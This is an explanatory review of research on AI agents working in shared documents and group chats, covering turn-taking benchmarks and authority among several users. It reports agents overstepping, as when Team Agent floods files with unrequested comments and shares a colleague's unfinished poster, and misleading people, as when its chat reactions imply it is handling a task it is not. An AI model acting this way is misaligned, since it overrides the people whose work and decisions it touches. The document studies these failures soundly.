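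A person who comments on a passage instead of editing it is suggesting a wording and also acknowledging that the passage is someone else's. An agent that comments only because its developers have blocked direct editing behaves the same way without having recognised that the passage belongs to anyone.

Some of the interviewees also copied text into a private file to work on it undisturbed, and their co-authors then lost track of what they were doing. This means someone may be working on a section that looks idle in the shared document. All the projects were academic work published under the writers' names, and people may be less protective of a meeting agenda.

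### A week with agents that could only comment

In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026) built a shared editor in which people could create agents by filling in a profile with a role, expertise and skills. Every team member could edit every profile and use every agent. Fourteen teams, 30 people in all, wrote with it for a week. Most participants were students or university staff, and in all but one team the members already knew each other.

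The teams treated an agent's profile as its creator's own. They created 39 agents and later made eleven profile changes, ten of them by the agent's creator. Eleven changes are too few to prove much, since people may have had no reason to adjust a colleague's agent. The interviews are better evidence, because in all but two of the teams, people described agents as belonging to whoever had made them. One participant said of a partner's agents, "I considered his agents to be him. Kinda." Another did not want to return to an agent and find that it behaved differently.

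Team members treated the agents' output as open to everyone. They asked each other's agents questions and accepted or rejected suggestions that a colleague had requested. They accepted 136 suggestions that agents had made in reply to a human comment, and someone other than the commenter accepted 48 of them. In the fishery vocabulary, an agent's creator held the right of management, while the whole team held the right of withdrawal. Nobody had set up this division, since the software gave everyone both rights.

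The researchers did not let agents edit the text directly, partly because of earlier work on what edits mean socially, so the study cannot show how a team reacts when an agent rewrites someone's paragraph. It does show that agents' comments can also be a burden. Besides answering people, agents could run tasks across a whole document, such as checking grammar. These tasks produced 376 comments, from which the logs record only 16 accepted suggestions. Agents replied to human comments where someone was already working and had asked for help, but the document-wide comments could appear anywhere, and some people felt overwhelmed and ignored them. Most participants preferred to start agents by hand.

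A week is a short time for conventions to form. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model might have left fewer and better comments. Lehmann and colleagues also had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot.

### Team Agent

Much more active agents have since joined workplace teams. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied one called Team Agent at a large technology company. It had its own account and could read and act in a team's chats, documents and bug tracker without being asked. More than 20 teams used it over five months. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, choosing some who liked the agent and some who did not. Eleven of them were software engineers. The interviewees had used the agent for between a week and five months.

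Team Agent treated every file in a team's shared folder as equally current and authoritative. When two versions of a document differed, it often reported a contradiction where someone had only revised the text. One participant described arriving at work to find that the agent had covered documents with comments about errors and mismatches. Each comment sent a notification, and developers stopped what they were doing to look, which the participant said "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning."

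Team Agent was polite in form. It left the text alone and put its objections in comments, as the co-authors in Larsen-Ledet's interviews did. But those co-authors knew which version was live, and they presumably did not raise every discrepancy they could find. A comment leaves the author in control of the text but still gives them something to deal with. An author can easily handle a few comments, but an agent can write dozens overnight.

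Team Agent also created documents that nobody had asked for. When people traded ideas in a chat, it wrote the ideas up, and the team ended up with many files that no one opened. A written document suggests that someone has decided something or intends to, and people who are brainstorming may not want to give that impression.

In another case, a participant had left an unfinished poster in the team folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and that they could not wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted the link, even though the reply implied that the participant had not shown the poster yet. The agent had permission to open the folder, and presumably so did the colleagues, but the choice of when to show the poster belonged to the participant.

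Seniority also misled the agent. It tagged one team's vice president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it mistook a position in the organisation for involvement in the daily work. In chats, people often add an emoji to a message to show that somebody has dealt with it, so the agent's reactions could suggest that it had taken on a task. One participant found that when Team Agent responded to a request for help, colleagues assumed that someone was handling the problem and said nothing, but the agent was no help.

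Qadri and colleagues also heard praise. One participant called the agent a "lifesaver". Another complained about the documents it had "polluted" but said it had found a fault by a route no human would have tried. An agent that stayed out of other people's work entirely would have missed that fault.

The study relies on what participants remembered and chose to tell the interviewers. The researchers did not count unwanted comments or check how many were correct, so the study cannot show how often these failures happened. The interviewers had no part in building Team Agent, but its developers are among the paper's co-authors, and everyone involved worked at the same company. Employees there are probably more used to experimental software than most, so people at other workplaces might be less patient.

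### What colleagues expect of AI-supported work

Workers already have firm views about AI output that reaches them from a human colleague. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) invited 20,000 Microsoft employees to take a survey in July and August 2026 and received 1,534 valid responses. In one optional question, they asked what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that reaches the respondent. On this question, 991 people gave answers that the researchers could classify, and an answer could fall under several headings.

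| What the sender should do | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read and check the work before sending it | 630 | 63.6% |
| Understand it well enough to explain it and answer for it | 216 | 21.8% |
| Avoid leaving the recipient to check, shorten or redo it | 187 | 18.9% |
| Question the model's output instead of deferring to it | 165 | 16.6% |
| Disclose that AI was involved, and how much | 118 | 11.9% |
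| Report what they checked | 48 | 4.8% |
| State how much thought went in, and label rough work as rough | 17 | 1.7% |

The percentages count only people who raised a point unprompted in an open-ended answer, so far more than 1.7 percent might agree, if asked, that a rough draft should be labeled. Respondents disagreed more about disclosure than about checking. Fifty saw no need for special disclosure or thought the real lapse was failing to use AI. The survey covers a single company that encourages its staff to use AI tools, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

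Some of the complaints were about territory. One respondent, whose field was legal analysis, objected to colleagues who asked an AI for a legal analysis and then used it to argue with the respondent. Another had written a document, and a co-worker generated an AI summary of it and asked the author to check it. In both cases, colleagues consulted an AI instead of the person with the relevant expertise, then gave that person extra work.

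The most common expectation is that somebody reads the output before it goes out. Apparently nobody reviewed Team Agent's unprompted comments, so the first people to check them were the developers they interrupted. Making the agent responsible for its own comments would not satisfy many of the people Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed. When the survey asked about qualities such as taking ownership and sharing credit, 59 percent of respondents' explanations about AI said that accountability had to stay with humans. A team could name a person who answers for what its agent posts. For the agents in Lehmann's study, the creator was an obvious candidate, but Team Agent belonged to a whole team, and one participant compared it to an intern taking instructions from nine people.

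### Reading a document's stage, its editors and its customs

Suppose Marek and Joan are writing a proposal for a new refund process, and Ines asks an agent to check it. The proposal gives customers 30 days to return a product, but a file called "refunds v2" in the same folder gives them 14.

Before it reports a contradiction, the agent needs to know what stage each document has reached. If the team last worked on "refunds v2" in March and on the proposal yesterday, they have probably changed their minds. Dates can mislead, because correcting one typo makes an old draft look new. Text that relates the documents to each other is safer evidence, such as a line in the proposal saying that it replaces the earlier plan. Half-finished sentences and open comments suggest that the team is still writing and expects to remove inconsistencies itself. Explicit labels also help. A respondent in the Microsoft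 survey liked notes that call something a prototype and list what the sender will check next, and an agent could read such a note as easily as a colleague could. Users of Team Agent could stop it from reading a document by adding the tag "#NoAgent", but someone had to think of doing so beforehand, and the owner of the poster evidently had not.

If the 30 days still look like a mistake, the agent must decide whom to tell. The revision history shows that Marek wrote the section and that Ines corrected its commas yesterday. Larsen-Ledet's findings suggest telling Marek, as the original writer, even if he has not touched the section for two weeks, and he may be revising it in a private file. An agent that treated the latest editor as the owner would tell Ines, who knows nothing about the number. How much the history shows about ownership depends on how the team works. Six of the 14 teams in Lehmann's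 study divided their text by location, for example with one section per person, and an agent could probably recover that division from the edits. Other teams wrote throughout each other's text and had no territories for the history to show, so an agent might find none.

The agent also has to choose between commenting and editing directly. The best guide is how people have changed each other's words in this document. If Joan always suggests and never overwrites, the agent should do the same. If the two of them freely rewrite each other's text, a comment about a missing comma wastes their time. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs permission, since small edits upset Alex. A habit between two colleagues also doesn't automatically extend to a newcomer. According to Lehmann and colleagues, earlier research recommends presenting revisions as possibilities, especially between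 co-writers who don't know each other well. An agent that joined the document this morning is in that position.

When the signs of ownership conflict, a comment has an advantage over a direct edit because Marek can simply dismiss it, while an edit can be much harder to undo. When Team Agent set off a chain of edits in a shared document, its users could not easily separate the agent's changes from everyone else's and reverse them.

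## When an agent should speak in a group conversation

A message in a group chat reaches everyone at once, while a comment in the margin of a document can wait until the document's author has time for it. Whoever writes next in the chat has to answer the message, ignore it or talk around it. So before an agent decides what to write, it has to decide whether it is its turn to speak, a judgment people make all day without noticing.

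### How people settle whose turn it is

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, studied recordings of ordinary talk. Nobody fixes the order or length of turns in advance, yet people overwhelmingly talk one at a time. The explanation begins with the unit of talk that a speaker is entitled to, which may be a sentence, a clause, a phrase or a single word. Listeners can usually predict where the unit will end. At that point three rules apply, in this order:

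1. If the speaker has selected somebody, for instance by asking them a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak next. Nobody else has either.
2. If the speaker has selected nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the speaker may go on.

If the speaker goes on, all three rules apply again at the next point where the turn could end. In one transcript, Sara asks Ben whether he wants some of what she is offering, then asks Bill, and each man answers for himself. In another, Jim asks whether "any a' you guys" has read a story about Walter Mitty, and both Ken and Roger reply.

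When someone asks one person a question, the next turn therefore briefly belongs to that person, and others should not answer in their place. When the newcomer asked Marek why the currency table had two rate columns, she gave Marek the next turn, but the agent answered instead.

If she had asked the whole chat, anyone could have answered, including the agent. But "whoever starts first" is a fair rule only when participants respond at roughly the same speed. An agent that replies in four seconds could follow every rule and still take over the chat, because it will answer nearly every open question first, and colleagues who would have answered in five minutes will stop trying.

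### What replaces these cues in a chat thread

In conversation, a speaker can choose who goes next with a glance, and everyone hears when somebody begins. If two people start together, one usually breaks off. In a chat, both finish typing and both messages appear. Ten minutes of silence may mean that nobody knows the answer or that the person who knows it is at lunch. People in a chat therefore decide when to speak mainly by looking at who is being addressed, who opened the thread and who is already answering.

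A name, an @-mention or a reply attached to a message shows who is being addressed, but many questions have an addressee without any of these. Sacks and colleagues found that the next turn tends to go back to whoever spoke before the current speaker. If Marek writes that he split the table last week and the newcomer replies "Why two columns?", she is asking Marek. An agent that only looked for names would treat her question as open to everyone.

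The person who opened a thread usually knows what would settle it. Suppose Ines starts a thread to collect objections to a plan, and after two replies an agent posts a summary with a decision. The agent has closed a discussion that was Ines's to close. An objection from the agent might have been welcome.

Someone who writes "let me check" has claimed the job of answering, much as Marek claimed his bug, though this claim probably lapses within hours. A partial answer can also claim that job, even when an agent gives it, as Team Agent's users found.

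In some teams, a question addressed to one person in a public channel is meant for anyone who knows the answer, and the name only suggests who is likely to know.

### When participants would have wanted a message

A useful message can come at a bad moment even when nobody in particular has the turn. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built PITCH, a benchmark in which the message is fixed and a model decides only when to post it.

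The researchers put 89 people, many of them from universities, into groups of two to four. The groups held 35 typed conversations of 15 to 25 minutes to discuss a research question or plan something like a weekend trip. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as a price or a correction. For each message, group members marked the ideal turn to insert it after and an acceptable window, from the first point where it was relevant to the last where it was still useful. They could also reject the message entirely. They then saw one another's choices and could change their own. This produced 1,091 judgments.

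People agreed on rough timing far more than on the exact moment. Only 30 percent of messages had a turn that everyone considered ideal, but 77 percent had at least one that everyone considered acceptable. On average, a participant's ideal turn was also ideal for 40.6 percent of the rest of the group and acceptable to 76.1 percent. The median gap between the earliest and latest ideal turns was two turns, but for a tenth of messages it was 19 or more. Groups tended to agree when a message answered a direct question, such as what the bus fare was, and to disagree when it fitted in two places. For example, a suggestion about snacks could go where food first came up or where the group returned to it much later.

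The scoring therefore allows more than one correct answer. It measures whether a placement matches at least one person's ideal turn, falls inside at least one person's window, or falls inside everyone's window. The last measure covers only the 296 messages for which everyone's windows share a turn.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, most of them with and without extended reasoning. In the live condition, a model saw the conversation one turn at a time and answered yes or no at each turn, and its first yes was final. In an easier condition, it could see five turns ahead. In the easiest, it read the whole transcript and picked a turn. The researchers also paid people who had not been in the conversations to do the live task and gave them a bonus for acceptable placements.

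| Who decided, and how | Someone's ideal turn | Inside someone's window | Inside everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| A random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

Models can evidently tell where a message belongs once they know how the conversation went, but they post it too soon when the conversation is live. They placed 46.4 percent of messages before any participant's window had opened and only 1.0 percent after every window had closed. On average, they spoke 27 percent of the way through a conversation, while participants placed the same messages about halfway through.

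Lay people also spoke too early, in 39.7 percent of cases, so much of the difficulty lies in the task. They did better than the models' average, but not better than every model. The best configuration, a version of Gemini 3.6 Flash, matched someone's ideal turn 32.8 percent of the time, well above the lay figure, and the worst did so 6.2 percent of the time.

Models may speak too early partly because they have to decide again at every turn. Suppose the first acceptable moment comes after 25 turns, and a model has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to speak at each one. It will speak too early about 47 percent of the time, even though almost all of its decisions are right. An agent in a real chat has the same problem, because each new message is another chance to interrupt.

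The models' stated reasons point to a further cause. Wang and colleagues had another model classify the justifications given for speaking in 4,349 live runs. The justification was that the message fitted the current topic in 92.8 percent of cases and that this was the right moment in 7.0 percent. Only 0.14 percent weighed waiting, but this is weak evidence that models rarely consider it, because the sample contains only decisions to speak. Still, a model that considers only relevance will post as soon as a topic comes up, and the participants often wanted the message later.

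The participants could see the whole conversation when they made their choices, so no live agent could be expected to match them fully. They had also written the messages to be useful, and they judged that a message should never appear in only 44 of 1,091 cases. PITCH therefore provides little evidence about agents that have nothing useful to add.

### Deciding whether to speak before writing

Software that calls a chat model after every message, and posts whatever comes back, has already decided that the model will speak. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProACT*, make this a separate decision. After each message their agent goes through three steps:

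1. It diagnoses the conversation, looking for one of eight kinds of breakdown: conflict, uncertainty, an incomplete plan, a forgotten constraint, drift from the goal, a discussion going in circles, one-sided participation, or a risky commitment. It also considers whether the group is making progress and whether a question is already directed to someone else.
2. If the diagnosis does not justify a message, it stays silent.
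3. If it does, the agent picks a short set of instructions written for that kind of breakdown and produces one brief message.

Suppose Marek and Ines agree in the chat to raise the limit on payment attempts to five. If they seem to have forgotten that Joan lowered the limit last month, the agent could remind them and leave the decision to her.

The researchers tested this on 3,244 moments from GitHub discussions, meeting transcripts and some synthetic conversations. Language models labelled the moments, and two doctoral students settled the doubtful ones. Half of the final set called for speaking and half for silence. Where the label was silence, GPT-5.4 replied every time without the method and 39.3 percent of the time with it. A smaller model acting as judge rated 89.6 percent of the agent's choices at these moments as appropriate, up from 65.2 percent.

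The 65.2 percent figure is odd because it means the judge approved of nearly two-thirds of the replies posted when, according to the labels, the agent should have said nothing. Either the judge was lenient or many of the labels were debatable. The plain version of GPT-5.4 also seems to have had no way to stay silent, so giving it one might have achieved some of the same gain without any diagnosis.

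A drawback of the method is that the agent sometimes stays silent at moments labelled for speaking. Yang and colleagues report that it was inappropriately silent at only 4.7 percent of these moments. But that figure leaves out the 83.5 percent of its silences there that the judge excused, so the agent must have stayed silent at about 28 percent of the moments. Some of the excuses were good, because participants were already answering each other. The silences that the judge rejected included one where somebody had asked for clarification and nobody had replied.

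### Training a model to stay silent

A language model has to produce at least one token, a small piece of text, whenever software calls it. *DiscussLLM* (Patel, Melvin and colleagues, 2025) lets the model stay silent by reserving one character as a silence token. If the model's first token is that character, it stops and no message appears. Otherwise, it writes a message.

Training the model required conversations in which an assistant mostly keeps quiet. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, took questions from Yahoo Answers, invented a setting for each one, and wrote a discussion among two to six people. Each discussion included one good reason for an AI assistant to speak, such as a factual error. The model was trained to output the assistant's message at that point and the silence token at every other turn. Only these outputs counted towards the training loss, so the model did not learn to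 imitate the human speakers. Another version needed less computation because a small classifier decided when to speak and called the larger model only to write the message.

On turns where silence was right, the trained model stayed silent 96.6 percent of the time, the classifier 93.2 percent and an untrained model 81.7 percent. A model that never spoke would score 100 percent on this measure, called "interruption accuracy" in the paper, so the figures cannot show whether the models had learned when to speak or only to speak less.

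Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026), in *When2Speak*, used a similar method on 16,000 synthetic conversations and counted both kinds of error. The false interruption rate is the share of silent turns on which a model speaks, and the missed intervention rate is the share of speaking turns on which it stays silent. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | False interruptions | Missed interventions |
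|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| Trained on the examples | 4.4% | 52.1% |
| Then trained by reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% |

Training on examples turned a model that interrupted most of the time into one that missed half of its chances to help. The two smallest models in the study stopped speaking altogether. The assistant speaks on only about one turn in seven in the data, so a model that always stays silent matches the data on about six turns in seven.

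Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good choices instead of having it copy examples, recovered many of the missed interventions but also led to more interruptions. Because turns that call for silence are so common in the dataset, the model makes about two more interruptions per conversation and about 0.6 more useful contributions. Whether the contributions justify the interruptions depends on the team. A group checking a contract might think so, but the developers who lost a morning to Team Agent's comments would not.

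Another result from Nama and colleagues supports separating the decision to speak from writing the message, as ProACT does. In the versions above, the model only had to produce a "speak" or "silent" token. After training on examples, Llama 3.1 8B missed 77 percent of its chances to speak when it had to write the actual message instead of the "speak" token.

In both studies, a language model wrote the conversations and chose where the assistant should speak, so no people were present to react to its messages.

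### Waiting for the group

An agent can also be designed to wait before speaking. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that joins spoken meetings about a document it has read. When someone misstates the document, or asks a question it could answer, the agent notes the problem. By default it speaks only if it detects the same problem a second time and nobody has resolved it in between.

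The researchers tested the agent on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers. In matched cases, a speaker made a false claim, and either the others went along with it or the speaker then corrected it. The agent stayed silent after 97 percent of the corrections and spoke up after 77 percent of the uncorrected claims. When the researchers removed the waiting and the check for corrections, it stayed silent in only 16 percent of the self-corrected cases, mostly because it spoke before the person could finish the correction. With waiting in place, nearly all of its errors were failures to speak up about an uncorrected claim.

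In live meetings with 23 people, the agent could also raise a hand and wait for someone to call on it. Ten participants preferred this, five preferred that it speak directly, and eight said it depended. Raising a hand changes which turn-taking rule applies, because the agent waits for a person to select it instead of trying to start first.

### Varying who was asked

These studies measure when a message is welcome, which is only part of thread ownership. The agent's four-second answer to the newcomer was a problem because she had asked Marek. It would probably still have scored well, because it was correct and came straight after a direct question, where PITCH's participants were most likely to agree that a message belonged.

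PITCH is not built to detect this. A placement counts as acceptable if it falls inside anyone's window, so the newcomer's approval would be enough even if Marek objected. The researchers also removed participants' names and phrases such as "to answer your question", which could have given away where the messages belonged. ProACT told its judge to mark an agent down for prematurely answering a question addressed to someone else. But the same yes-or-no rating also covered interrupting and duplicating, so the results do not show how often this happened.

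A test of whether an agent considers who was asked would vary the addressee and keep the conversation and the answer the same. The newcomer would ask Marek, the whole chat or the agent, and the agent would know the answer each time. An agent that considered only relevance would reply in all three cases.

*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) presents LOOKAWAY, the closest existing test. In its 40 scripted conversations, two people share a virtual room with an agent, which must respond when they address it and otherwise stay silent. On turns with a clear addressee, two small open models chose correctly whether to respond 99.5 and 98.6 percent of the time. A third, Nemotron 3, responded to 61.9 percent of the turns meant for the other person, including some that used that person's name.

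On other turns, the wording didn't show who was being addressed, as in "What time does that place close?" Qwen 3.6, one of the two better models, was right on 56 percent of these turns, barely better than guessing. It was right 99.5 percent of the time when the software added a line stating whom the speaker was facing and the speaker was facing the intended person. When the speaker faced the wrong party, both of the better models usually still relied on the direction, as a person with nothing else to go on would. These results suggest that chat software could help an agent a good deal by passing on which message each reply belongs to, but that a reply attached to the wrong message would mislead it.

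LOOKAWAY still leaves out the hard case, in which an agent has a correct answer to a question that is someone else's to answer, as the agent in Marek's chat did. Much of what LOOKAWAY's speakers say to each other is side talk or shared memories, to which an agent has little to add, so it loses nothing by staying silent. A full test would also vary how long Marek leaves the question unanswered, because after a day the newcomer, and perhaps Marek too, might be glad if somebody else replied.

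## Whose instruction counts when users disagree

An agent can stay silent when a question is addressed to someone else, but it can't always stay neutral when two users give it opposite instructions, because doing nothing may give one of them what they wanted. To choose well, it needs to know who holds the decision right, meaning the authority to settle the question for the group. That person often isn't the most senior one in the conversation or the last to speak.

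### Who decided Python's proposals

The programming language Python has a long public record of who decided what. People who want to change the language write an enhancement proposal, and others discuss it by email. Until July 2018, the project's leader, titled Benevolent Dictator For Life, made the final decision. Sharma, Savarimuthu and Stanger (2021), in *Influence of Roles in Decision-Making during OSS Development*, examined 466 proposals and the roughly 91,000 emails about them.

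Someone other than the leader decided 51 of these proposals. The leader delegated decisions about language changes to the people he thought knew the subject best. Developers discussed nearly half of the 51 mainly on one mailing list, about packaging Python code, and Nick Coghlan, an experienced developer, decided most of those. The leader still joined the discussion of 48 of the 51. An agent that obeyed the most senior person in those threads would have followed someone who had delegated the decision.

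Counting messages would not have identified the decision-maker either. The people who wrote the 51 proposals sent 4,190 emails about them, the people who decided them sent 1,328, and the leader sent 791. Authors wrote so much because the project expected them to build support, but arguing for a proposal did not give them the right to accept it.

Even when the leader decided, he usually confirmed a view that others had already reached. Sharma and colleagues read the emails about 248 accepted or rejected proposals and found a stated reason for 193 of the decisions. Where the community had formed a collective view, the leader or his delegate agreed with it 99 percent of the time. His right to decide mattered most where the community remained split, and there he accepted 15 proposals and rejected 10. He also overrode people occasionally, once with the words "Python is not a democracy."

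The 99 percent figure may be too high because it rests on the reasons people gave when announcing decisions, and a leader has some incentive to present a decision as the community's. The leader also decided most of the controversial proposals himself, so the 51 show that delegation worked in fairly easy cases.

### When silence counts as agreement

Among the reasons behind the leader's decisions, Sharma and colleagues found 43 cases of "lazy consensus", second only to the 57 in which people had openly agreed. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, defines lazy consensus as an announcement that "silence gives assent". According to the Apache Software Foundation's guide to decision-making, it works like this:

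1. A contributor states on a public mailing list what they intend to do.
2. They wait, usually for 72 hours.
3. If nobody objects, they go ahead. Anyone who does object should give a legitimate reason and be willing to discuss alternatives.

Apache OpenOffice, one of the foundation's projects, chose a 72-hour wait to allow for time zones and people's other commitments, and recommends waiting longer around a weekend.

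Lazy consensus, which treats silence as agreement, does not apply to code changes in projects that require a review first. When Apache projects vote on a code change, a single qualified voter can veto it by giving a technical justification, and no majority can override the veto. Nobody can veto a release, which needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for than against. If someone finds a serious problem with a release, the release manager usually has the final say. An agent that applied one ranking of the project's members to every decision would therefore get either code changes or releases wrong, because the same person can block a code change but not a release.

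Apache voters can also vote "-0", which means roughly that they would rather the project didn't do something but won't block it. People in a team chat rarely label their objections this clearly, and an agent that treated every complaint as a veto would get little done.

Lazy consensus could have prevented the agent's mistake with Joan's payment limit. If the agent had posted on Tuesday that it would raise the limit to five on Friday unless someone objected, Joan could have mentioned the bank. But silence counts as consent only if the team has agreed that it does and the right people have seen the announcement. OpenOffice expects everyone who cares about the project to watch what is happening. An agent could post forty such announcements in a morning, and most would draw no objections only because nobody had read them.

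### A model with several principals

Lazy consensus works when nobody objects. Once people do disagree, an agent needs some way to weigh their wishes. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang and colleagues, who traced the one-user assumption to models' training, express the choice as an optimisation problem:

$$\text{choose } a \in \mathcal{F}(C^{\text{share}}, \Pi) \text{ to maximise } w_1 U_1(a; C_1, p_1) + \dots + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N)$$

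The agent chooses an action *a*, such as sending a reply, using a tool or disclosing a fact. The other symbols mean the following:

- *N* is the number of users, and *i* stands for any one of them.
- *Uᵢ* is user *i*'s utility, a number for how well the action serves that person. It covers success at their task, their privacy and their preferences.
- *Cᵢ* is the user's private context, such as background that the others cannot see.
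- *pᵢ* describes the user's authority.
- *wᵢ* is the weight given to that user's utility. It is zero or more, and somebody outside the model sets it.
- *C* with the label "share" is the information that users have made available to the agent under the access rules.
- Π is an explicit policy, and ℱ is the set of actions that the policy allows.

The policy contains two kinds of rule that no amount of utility can outweigh. Under a precedence rule, the agent may not grant a request if doing so means failing a conflicting request that has more authority behind it. Under an access rule, it may reveal private information only to people the policy authorises.

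Suppose that Ines asks a shared agent to raise the payment limit to five, while Joan has asked it to keep the limit at three. Joan has also told the agent in private about the bank's threat. The policy gives Joan the higher authority over this setting and does not let Ines see what Joan said about the bank. Both women have a weight of 1, and the utilities are invented:

| Action | Ines | Joan | Sum | Allowed? |
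|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to five | 10 | 2 | 12 | No, because of precedence |
| Keep it at three and tell Ines about the bank | 7 | 4 | 11 | No, because of access |
| Keep it at three and send Joan the figures from the log | 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Keep it at three and do nothing else | 0 | 6 | 6 | Yes |

Without the policy, the agent would raise the limit, since that action has the highest sum. The policy rules out the top two actions, so the agent sends Joan the figures and leaves the decision to her. Giving Ines a larger weight would not change this, because weights only affect the choice among permitted actions. If Joan's weight were more than five times Ines's, the agent would keep the limit and do nothing else.

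The policy matters far more than the weights. If the policy ranked people by seniority and Ines were a director, the precedence rule would forbid the last three actions and the agent would have to raise the limit. The formula works equally well with either policy, and it cannot determine which of the two women owns the setting. Adding the utilities also assumes that five points for Ines benefit her as much as five points for Joan benefit Joan, which is hard to check.

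### Muses-Bench

To see how well models follow such policies, Yang and colleagues tested 26 of them on a benchmark called Muses-Bench. The researchers fixed the weights and rules in advance, so the benchmark measures obedience to a stated policy and does not ask a model to devise a fair one. It has three scenarios:

- **Instruction following.** Two to ten users send requests, some of which conflict, and the higher authority wins. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models, while an engineer wants to continue and write about it on a personal blog. In one set of 304 cases, the model says which requests it would accept. In another set of 1,298, it has to carry them out.
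- **Access control.** The model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Other users ask for it too, sometimes under false pretences.
- **Meeting coordination.** The model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the 216 cases, it learns some of the constraints only if it asks.

For the choice of requests, the researchers used a selection F1 score:

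$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{valid requests accepted}}{\text{all requests accepted} + \text{all valid requests}}$$

Suppose four of eight requests are valid. A model that accepts three of those and one invalid request scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4), or 75 percent. A model that accepts all eight scores 2 × 4 / (8 + 4), or 67 percent, so accepting every request still earns a fairly good score.

These are the results for six of the models, in percent. "Privacy" is the share of unauthorised users who learned nothing confidential, and "service" is the share of authorised users who received what they asked for.

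| Model | Selection F1 | Carrying out requests | Privacy | Service | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

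The best models almost always pick the right requests when each user's authority is stated. GPT-5.2 did poorly, mainly because it left out requests it should have accepted. It accepted only 45.8 percent of them and found exactly the right set in 11.2 percent of cases.

Even strong models do worse work when users disagree. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94.2 percent of the constraints when users' requests were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. It kept nearly every secret but failed to serve about two in five authorised requests, which in a team would mean colleagues who cannot get at their own files. Some models also protected private information less well as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth.

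The meeting scenario gives the best evidence that dealing with several people makes a task harder in itself. When the researchers reran it on four models with the same calendars but let a single organiser speak for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 points. The scheduling problem had not changed, so much of the difficulty must have come from keeping track of who had said what.

A written list of who outranks whom does not always help an agent handle conflicting instructions. Yang and colleagues gave four models an authenticated register of everyone's role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8, and the changes for the other two were small enough to be chance. A team that writes its decision rights into an instruction file should therefore check that its agent's behaviour improves.

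All the cases are synthetic. Paid raters found most of a sample of 60 cases plausible, but the sample came only from the access and meeting scenarios. Nobody outside the research team checked whether the cases about conflicting instructions resemble real workplaces, and those are the cases where the benchmark equates authority with rank.

### A junior engineer's release

Muses-Bench assigns authority by job title. Chief executives get 9 or 10 points, vice-presidents 8, managers 6, senior engineers 4, junior engineers 2 and interns 1. In the instruction scenario, when two requests conflict, the one from the person with more points is correct.

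Suppose that Noor, the newcomer who asked about the currency table, has been on Marek's team for three months when Joan puts her in charge of the June release. On Wednesday Noor freezes the code, so only crash fixes may go in before Friday. On Thursday Karl, the sales director, tells the team's agent in the chat to add a discount field that a customer wants. Karl outranks Noor and spoke after her, so an agent that followed the most senior person or the latest instruction would add the field. But Noor owns the release, and under a convention like Apache's she would have the final say on what ships, however junior she is.

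Karl can still try to get the field legitimately by asking Noor for an exception or persuading Joan to put someone else in charge. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, Joan holds a right of alienation over the release because she can transfer control of it, and Noor holds the right of management. Karl may also own other decisions, such as the size of the discount. If Noor told the agent to change that figure, the agent should check with Karl for the same reason.

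Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rank is a crude stand-in for authority. They call the fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation" and argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent. They also tested a version of the instruction scenario in which they gave the most junior title the highest authority number and told the models that authority followed task ownership instead of title. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.3 to 63.6 percent, which suggests that it relied partly on titles, though the true drop could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points.

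This is encouraging because it means most of the models tested will follow a junior person if the prompt gives that person the higher number. But it doesn't test whether models can work out who owns something, since every user came with a number. The agent in Karl's chat would have only Joan's message appointing Noor, Noor's announcement of the freeze and whatever it knew about Karl's job.

A proper test would vary rank and ownership independently. Karl and Noor would make the same conflicting requests in every version, but Noor would own the release in half of them and Karl in the other half, and each would speak last equally often. An agent that always obeyed the director, or always obeyed the latest message, would then be right only half the time. Some versions should include a handover, so that an agent that remembers only the first owner fails.

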